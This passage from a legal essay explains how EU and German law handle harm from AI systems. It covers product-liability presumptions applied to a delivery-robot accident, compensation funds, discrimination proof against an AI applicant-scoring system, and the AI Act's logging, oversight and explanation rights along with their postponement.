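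Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but two articles help them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is close to a duty to explain, but it applies only within a lawsuit and at the court's discretion.

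Article 10 then adds presumptions, which Meyer and Krumm (2025) summarise. A court must presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- the product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, which can include duties under the AI Act, or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. The court also presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

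DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, complained that the bill went beyond what EU law required. It also warned that collective lawsuits, outside funding of litigation and incomplete rules on the burden of proof would together put Germany at a disadvantage as a business location.

### The robot case under the new rules

Suppose the manufacturer released the robot in January 2027. The woman shows the court her medical records and a witness statement that the robot drove straight into her. That should make her claim plausible, so she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the log, the camera images and the test results for crouching people. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court presumes a defect.

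If the manufacturer complies, she may argue that driving into a visible person is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer will probably reply that the robot worked as designed and that every vision system makes occasional mistakes. If the court agrees with the manufacturer, she can rely on the presumption for complex cases. Under a recital of the directive, a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics, or how they make causation harder to prove, for a court to accept that proof is excessively difficult. She must still show that a defect is likely, and the poor test results for crouching people would be good evidence of that. A collision is the typical consequence of failing to recognise a pedestrian, so the court would then presume causation.

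The manufacturer now needs its own evidence. It could use the log to show that she appeared less than 1.2 metres ahead, too late for any robot to stop. It could also try to show that the network would have recognised her if the operator had cleaned the camera. A dirty camera would not necessarily clear the manufacturer, since a robot made for pavements should presumably cope with some dirt or warn its operator about it.

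The injured person's legal position against the operator has hardly changed. If the robot met every reasonable safety expectation and the operator took proper care, she has no claim against the manufacturer or the operator.

### Insurance, funds and rules for machines

Compulsory insurance is one response to such gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance*, Faure (2022) recounts that the European Parliament wanted to require operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance and asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover. Insurance ensures that there is money to compensate victims even if the operator, such as a small delivery company, goes bankrupt. But liability insurance pays only if the operator is liable, so on its own it would not help a victim who cannot prove fault.

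A compensation fund could pay people injured by AI without requiring them to prove liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) recommends this approach because traditional liability depends on harm being foreseeable, and complex autonomous systems may behave unpredictably. However, a fund spreads the cost of accidents over everyone who pays into it, which weakens each manufacturer's reason to prevent them. Charging companies more when their systems cause more accidents would reduce this problem, but someone would then have to determine which company's system caused each accident.

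Before the EIS project began, Borges wrote a chapter on the potential of insurance and compensation funds for a volume edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. Only the chapter's title is openly available, in the volume's table of contents. Borges belonged to the EU's expert group on liability for new technologies from 2018 to 2020, according to the slides for a talk in Tokyo (Borges (2025), in *The legal framework for AI in the European Union*). The group's report has sections on both insurance and compensation funds.

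In the interview by Borges and Steffen, Borges expects a more fundamental change, in which the law, which now addresses people, starts to address machines too. Lawmakers would then have to reconsider what such norms contain, how to write them and what standard a machine has to meet. Borges did not mind whether people called them law or technical norms attached to the law. A German road traffic provision quoted in the Tokyo slides already comes close to addressing machines. It requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident prevention system that, when the car cannot avoid endangering human life, does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

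A norm of this kind for delivery robots might require them to stop for anything of a certain size in their path. A court could then compare the robot's behaviour with the norm without looking for a human mistake, but somebody would still have to pay the damages. Borges considers it a central question whether machines should become legal persons, and has pointed out that a computer could then own shares in a company. A robot with legal personality but no assets could not compensate the injured woman, so this idea would also require insurance or a fund.

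### Do presumptions make explanations unnecessary?

Under strict liability, an injured person can claim compensation without explaining why an AI system failed. If a drone had delivered the parcel and hit the woman, German aviation law would make its keeper liable without fault, up to a limit that Meyer and Krumm give as 750,000 special drawing rights (a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund) for aircraft of up to 500 kilograms. She would have to prove only that the drone's operation caused her injury, even if the drone used the same vision system as the robot. Hausding (2026) reports in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* that the German government has proposed similar keeper liability for e-scooters to make claims easier for accident victims. There is a good case for treating pavement robots the same way, because the operator profits from them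 and can insure against accidents, while pedestrians cannot avoid them.

Lohsse and his co-editors were more cautious, doubting whether strict liability was an appropriate response to AI, given the aim of preserving its economic benefits. Strict liability also would not remove every dispute about facts. A court may reduce the woman's compensation if she carelessly stepped in front of the robot, and an operator who has paid her may want to recover the money from the manufacturer. That dispute between the two companies can require a close look at the network, but she need not wait for it to end.

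The argument from the right to a fair trial is stronger where the law uses presumptions, because the party they work against must have a real chance to rebut them. A manufacturer that can't explain its own network may be unable to do so, and will then be liable much as under strict liability. This is harsh but does not seem unfair, because that right guarantees a party the chance to present its evidence, and the manufacturer chose a design that produces little of it.

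The woman also needs protection if the manufacturer does offer an explanation. Suppose its expert testifies that an unusual reflection, not her posture, led the network to label her a bag. She cannot contest this unless her own expert can test it on the network. The same concern led the CJEU to require understandable reasons in CK's case. If a court accepted the testimony untested, she could lose the presumption because of a false explanation.

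## Proving discrimination in hiring, and the EU AI Act

A company in Saarbrücken advertises for accountants and receives 500 applications in a year. An AI system scores each applicant, and a recruiter invites people from the top of the list for interviews. One applicant, an experienced accountant of Turkish origin, gets a standard rejection letter. She suspects that her origin counted against her, but she does not know her score or whom the company invited. She may not even know that the company uses an AI system to score applicants.

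Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) forbids employers to disadvantage applicants because of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity. An applicant who suffers such discrimination can receive compensation under the Act, but not the job. In a lecture in Trier, *Diskriminierung durch künstliche Intelligenz*, Borges (2021) pointed out that bans on discrimination neither forbid arbitrary decisions nor protect people against wrong ones. If a system misreads the dates on an applicant's CV and classifies her as a beginner, the AGG does not help her unless the error is connected with a protected characteristic.

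### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under section 3(1) of the AGG, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than a comparable person because of a protected characteristic. An employer using a system that deducts points for Turkish names would therefore discriminate directly, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Section 3(2) covers indirect discrimination, where a criterion looks neutral but can put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Using such a criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Borges gave the example of a landlord choosing between tenants from Rotenbühl and Burbach, two districts of Saarbrücken. The landlord looks only at the address, but more foreigners live in Burbach.

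Borges called the word "because" the core problem. On a strict reading, a characteristic caused a rejection only if the applicant would have succeeded without it. This is hard to establish when a decision depends on many factors. This test can fail even when discrimination is obvious. If an employer would have rejected someone for her origin alone, and also for her poor grades alone, the employer can say that neither was decisive. German labour courts therefore require only that the characteristic was one of several motives.

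Section 22 makes discrimination easier for applicants to prove. If an applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not break the rules. As with the presumptions in product liability, a company that cannot explain how its system ranked applicants will struggle to show that origin played no part.

### What invitation rates can suggest

The applicant still has to prove the indications. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants were of Turkish origin, and the company invited 10 of them (10%) and 80 of the other 400 (20%). If the invitations were unrelated to origin, a gap this large would arise by chance only two or three times in a hundred.

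However, such rates are only useful evidence if there are enough applicants. With a tenth of the applicants, the same rates would mean 1 invitation among 10 people and 8 among 40. Chance alone would leave the smaller group with at most one invitation in about two out of five such rounds, so these figures would be very weak evidence of discrimination.

Even the larger figures do not show what caused the gap. Suppose some applicants hold a German accounting certificate:

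| | Applicants of Turkish origin | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 6 of 20 invited (30%) | 72 of 240 invited (30%) |
| Without the certificate | 4 of 80 invited (5%) | 8 of 160 invited (5%) |
| All | 10 of 100 invited (10%) | 80 of 400 invited (20%) |

Among people with the same qualification, the rates are identical. The system probably did not penalise Turkish origin as such, so the claim of direct discrimination looks weak. But only 20% of the applicants of Turkish origin have the certificate, against 60% of the others, so relying on it may be indirect discrimination. The company would then have to show that the job requires the certificate. That is easy if the accountant will prepare German tax returns, but harder if she will write reports in English for a foreign parent company.

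The EU's equality directives allow national law to accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2010 that statistics can also count as indications under section 22, but that a low share of women in senior positions was not enough on its own. Invitation rates from the employer's own selection procedure are better evidence because they concern the decisions in dispute, but they are difficult for the applicant to get.

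### When the employer refuses to answer

Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, had a similar problem. In 2006, a German company rejected her twice for essentially the same job, without interviewing her or giving reasons. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired. The Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether EU law entitled her to this information.

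In *Meister* (case C-415/10, 2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the requirements has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else. However, a national court may take an employer's refusal to give any information into account when it decides whether there are enough indications of discrimination. The CJEU also thought it relevant that the company did not dispute Meister's qualifications and had not invited her to an interview either time she applied. The Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

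The ruling gives employers some reason not to stay completely silent, but a company can avoid the risk with a few bland sentences about a strong field of applicants. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2022) examined the problem for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and concluded that the AGG was only partly equipped for automated decisions, especially in its enforcement. A draft reform of the AGG followed in April 2026. The civil rights organisation GFF (2026) commented that the draft essentially implemented the minimum that EU directives required.

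### Testing the machine

Borges was more optimistic. His main thesis was that machine decisions allow much better protection against discrimination than human ones, because they are often reproducible. An expert can resubmit the applicant's CV with only the name changed. If she scores 61 points under her own name and 74 under a German one, and the recruiter invited everyone above 70, the name is the reason she was not invited. This test does not work on a human recruiter, who would remember the first CV and may not know his own motives. A company can also run such tests before it uses the system.

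The lecture described several limits. A decision may depend on too much data or too many factors to reproduce. CVs are fairly easy to vary, but in a video interview even the colour of the background might matter, and an expert can't test every such detail. Even with a CV, if the system infers an applicant's origin from a university in Izmir, changing only the name won't reveal the inference, and replacing the university also changes a real qualification.

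The legal limits were more serious. Borges noted that companies had no duty to preserve the data or hand them over for a check. He therefore wanted a legal framework for machine decisions that centred on testing and included rules on who may access a system and for what purpose. The draft AI Act of April 2021 relied on manufacturers' own tests, while Borges preferred tests by independent third parties. He thought the draft covered only a small part of the subject, in a way that resembled the EU's machinery safety rules.

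### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the systems that are normally classed as high-risk, including those intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The final text has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow preparatory task. A program that converts CVs into a common format may therefore be exempt. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as a program that scores applicants on their suitability.

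Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, questioned the Commission's assumption that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk under the draft AI Act. Hauer, Krafft, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and a fourth author (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, tried to replace such guesses with a count. They took the platform Lernende Systeme's list of AI products and projects from Germany, cleaned it up in several rounds, and worked with experts in computer science and law to classify the entries under the April 2021 draft.

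About 30% of the systems would have been regulated in some way, and the rest were low-risk. This is consistent with the Commission's 10%, because a system can be regulated without being high-risk, for example if users only have to be told that they are dealing with AI. Hauer and colleagues warned that the database was not representative. They also found, and this may matter more to a lawyer, that the experts often could not tell whether some provisions applied to a particular system.

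A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used a language model to classify the riskiest use case of each of 628 German AI start-ups. It found the Act's impact broader than people often assume, and recommended revisiting the expected share of high-risk systems. Neither count establishes how many systems the law will cover. Hauer and colleagues used a draft of the Act. The final version narrowed the definition of AI, introduced the exception for harmless systems and added rules for general-purpose models. It also gave people like the rejected accountant the right to be told that a high-risk system is involved and the right to an explanation on request.

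Sesing and Angela Tschech, a labour law researcher, covered the AGG and the draft together in a 2022 article for MMR. Only the title seems to be openly available, so it is unclear how much they thought the draft would help applicants. In an earlier article of her own, Tschech supported the call for courts and legislators to act against discrimination by algorithms, although existing law already offered many starting points.

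### Logs, instructions and notice

The Act's duties fill some of the gaps that Borges described. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not expressly require a recruitment system to store each applicant's data and score, which an expert would need to repeat the ranking.

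Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations, any functions that help to explain its output and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The figures for particular groups could come close to the comparison the applicant needs, but the provider gives them to the employer, and they would describe the system in general rather than this company's invitations.

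Article 26 benefits the applicant herself, because an employer that uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. This is only a notice, but without it she might never think to ask for an explanation. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system at the workplace.

### Excessive trust

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

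In the interview by Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen, Sesing-Wagenpfeil said that he would once have valued maximising trust in AI. Psychologists in the EIS project persuaded him that trust should be calibrated, so that people trust a system where it works and distrust it where it does not. Wherever the law requires a human in the loop, he warned, "overtrust jeopardizes this concept". He named discrimination law as an area where lawyers should take automation bias into account.

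A recruiter who trusts the system opens the 90 top-ranked files and finds 90 good candidates, which seems to confirm that the system works. She never opens the file of the accountant in 140th place, so she cannot notice that the system underrated this candidate. It would be a better check to read a random sample of low-ranked applications before seeing their scores.

Better explanations may not solve this problem. Borges's lecture listed two hypotheses of the EIS project, that giving reasons makes people more willing to accept decisions and that it improves the decisions. Sesing-Wagenpfeil described an experiment, presented at the AISoLA conference, that is evidence against the second hypothesis. Different explanations changed how readily people overrode a system's recommendations but did not make their decisions more accurate. Some participants rejected correct recommendations because the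 explanation was weak. One experiment reported second-hand is limited evidence, but it suggests that a court should not treat an explanation accompanying a ranking as proof that the recruiter checked the ranking.

### Who holds the information

The employer can explain only what it knows, and several companies may have contributed to the ranking. Horn and Bunz (2025) describe a chain in which one company develops a general-purpose model, another builds it into a system, and a third uses the system. The Act imposes extensive duties on the model's developer, regulates the company that builds the system mainly if the system is high-risk, and regulates the company that uses it only to a limited degree.

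Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document new models, as HmbBfDI's *KI-Verordnung nimmt Anbieter in die Pflicht* (2025) explains. The documentation must also help companies that build systems on a model understand what it can and can't do, but they can't learn from it why the model ranked one accountant above another. The employer, who has to answer the applicant, is even further removed from the people who trained the model.

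An employer can also take on a provider's duties without noticing, a risk that Horn and Bunz stress. Suppose the recruiter pastes the 500 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then have to document and test a model it did not build.

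Descriptions of publicly shared models may offer little help with the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined more than 4.2 million descriptions of models and other repositories on Hugging Face. Explicit references to the Act were rare, and most stated who was responsible for compliance rather than how to achieve it.

Sesing-Wagenpfeil wrote about this chain in a 2025 article, which dblp lists as "GPAI-Modelle in der Wertschöpfungskette der KI-VO" (general-purpose AI models in the AI Act's value chain). Again, only the title seems to be openly available, so it is unclear whether he thinks the employer can demand the missing information from companies earlier in the chain.

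### Two rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. This right overlaps with the one that the CJEU recognised under the GDPR in CK's case.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
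| Role of humans | Decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which others draw strongly | Decision based on the system's output, even if a person makes it |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if she also considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

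Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke sees no significant difference in scope between Article 86 and the corresponding GDPR right, and concludes that the GDPR leaves little room for Article 86 after CK's case. In his view, Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the system's role.

That seems to underrate Article 86 in hiring, where a person usually makes the final choice. If the recruiter never opened the accountant's file, the ranking in effect decided her case and the GDPR should apply. But the GDPR right may fail if the recruiter read all 500 applications and used the score as one consideration among several, while Article 86 would still cover the decision. Knowing the system's role is also useful. If the employer answered "we read only applications with more than 70 points", she would learn that a machine had excluded her and which decision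 an expert ought to test.

Neither right entitles her to the other candidates' data or to the invitation rates. An explanation can still provide an indication of discrimination under section 22, for instance if it shows that the system gave weight to where she went to school. An employer's refusal should also be stronger evidence than it was in *Meister*. The equality directives did not oblige that company to disclose the information it withheld, whereas an employer that ignores Article 15 or Article 86 breaks the law.

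### What applies now

Most of the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had made the start depend on the availability of technical standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems, but the final regulation made that date fixed. The delay covers the duties on logs, instructions, oversight and notice. The EU justified it by the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the changes as more cosmetic than real and thought that the EU had only gained time.

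The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that recruitment systems already count as high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The employer has the better argument, because Annex III has legal effect only through the postponed rule. Until a court decides otherwise, the applicant should rely on the GDPR.

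Some other rules already help her a little. A recruitment chatbot must disclose that it is an AI system. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) emphasises that the Act's general transparency duties, which require this, apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the Commission reads it as covering job interviews.

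A new Article 4a also makes it easier for employers to look for discrimination. A company that wants to compare invitation rates by ethnic origin needs to know the applicants' origin, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. Employers may now exceptionally process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. The article does not oblige employers to check for bias. Those that do must not share the data with other parties and must delete them once they have corrected the bias, so the figures that would help the accountant most may no longer exist when she sues.

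Authorities that enforce equality law can request documents kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority. This power will be more useful once providers of high-risk systems have to produce those documents.

Some recruitment systems will remain outside these rules after December 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could keep using an older ranking system indefinitely, and because the exemption seems to cover the whole Act, its applicants might never obtain an explanation under Article 86.
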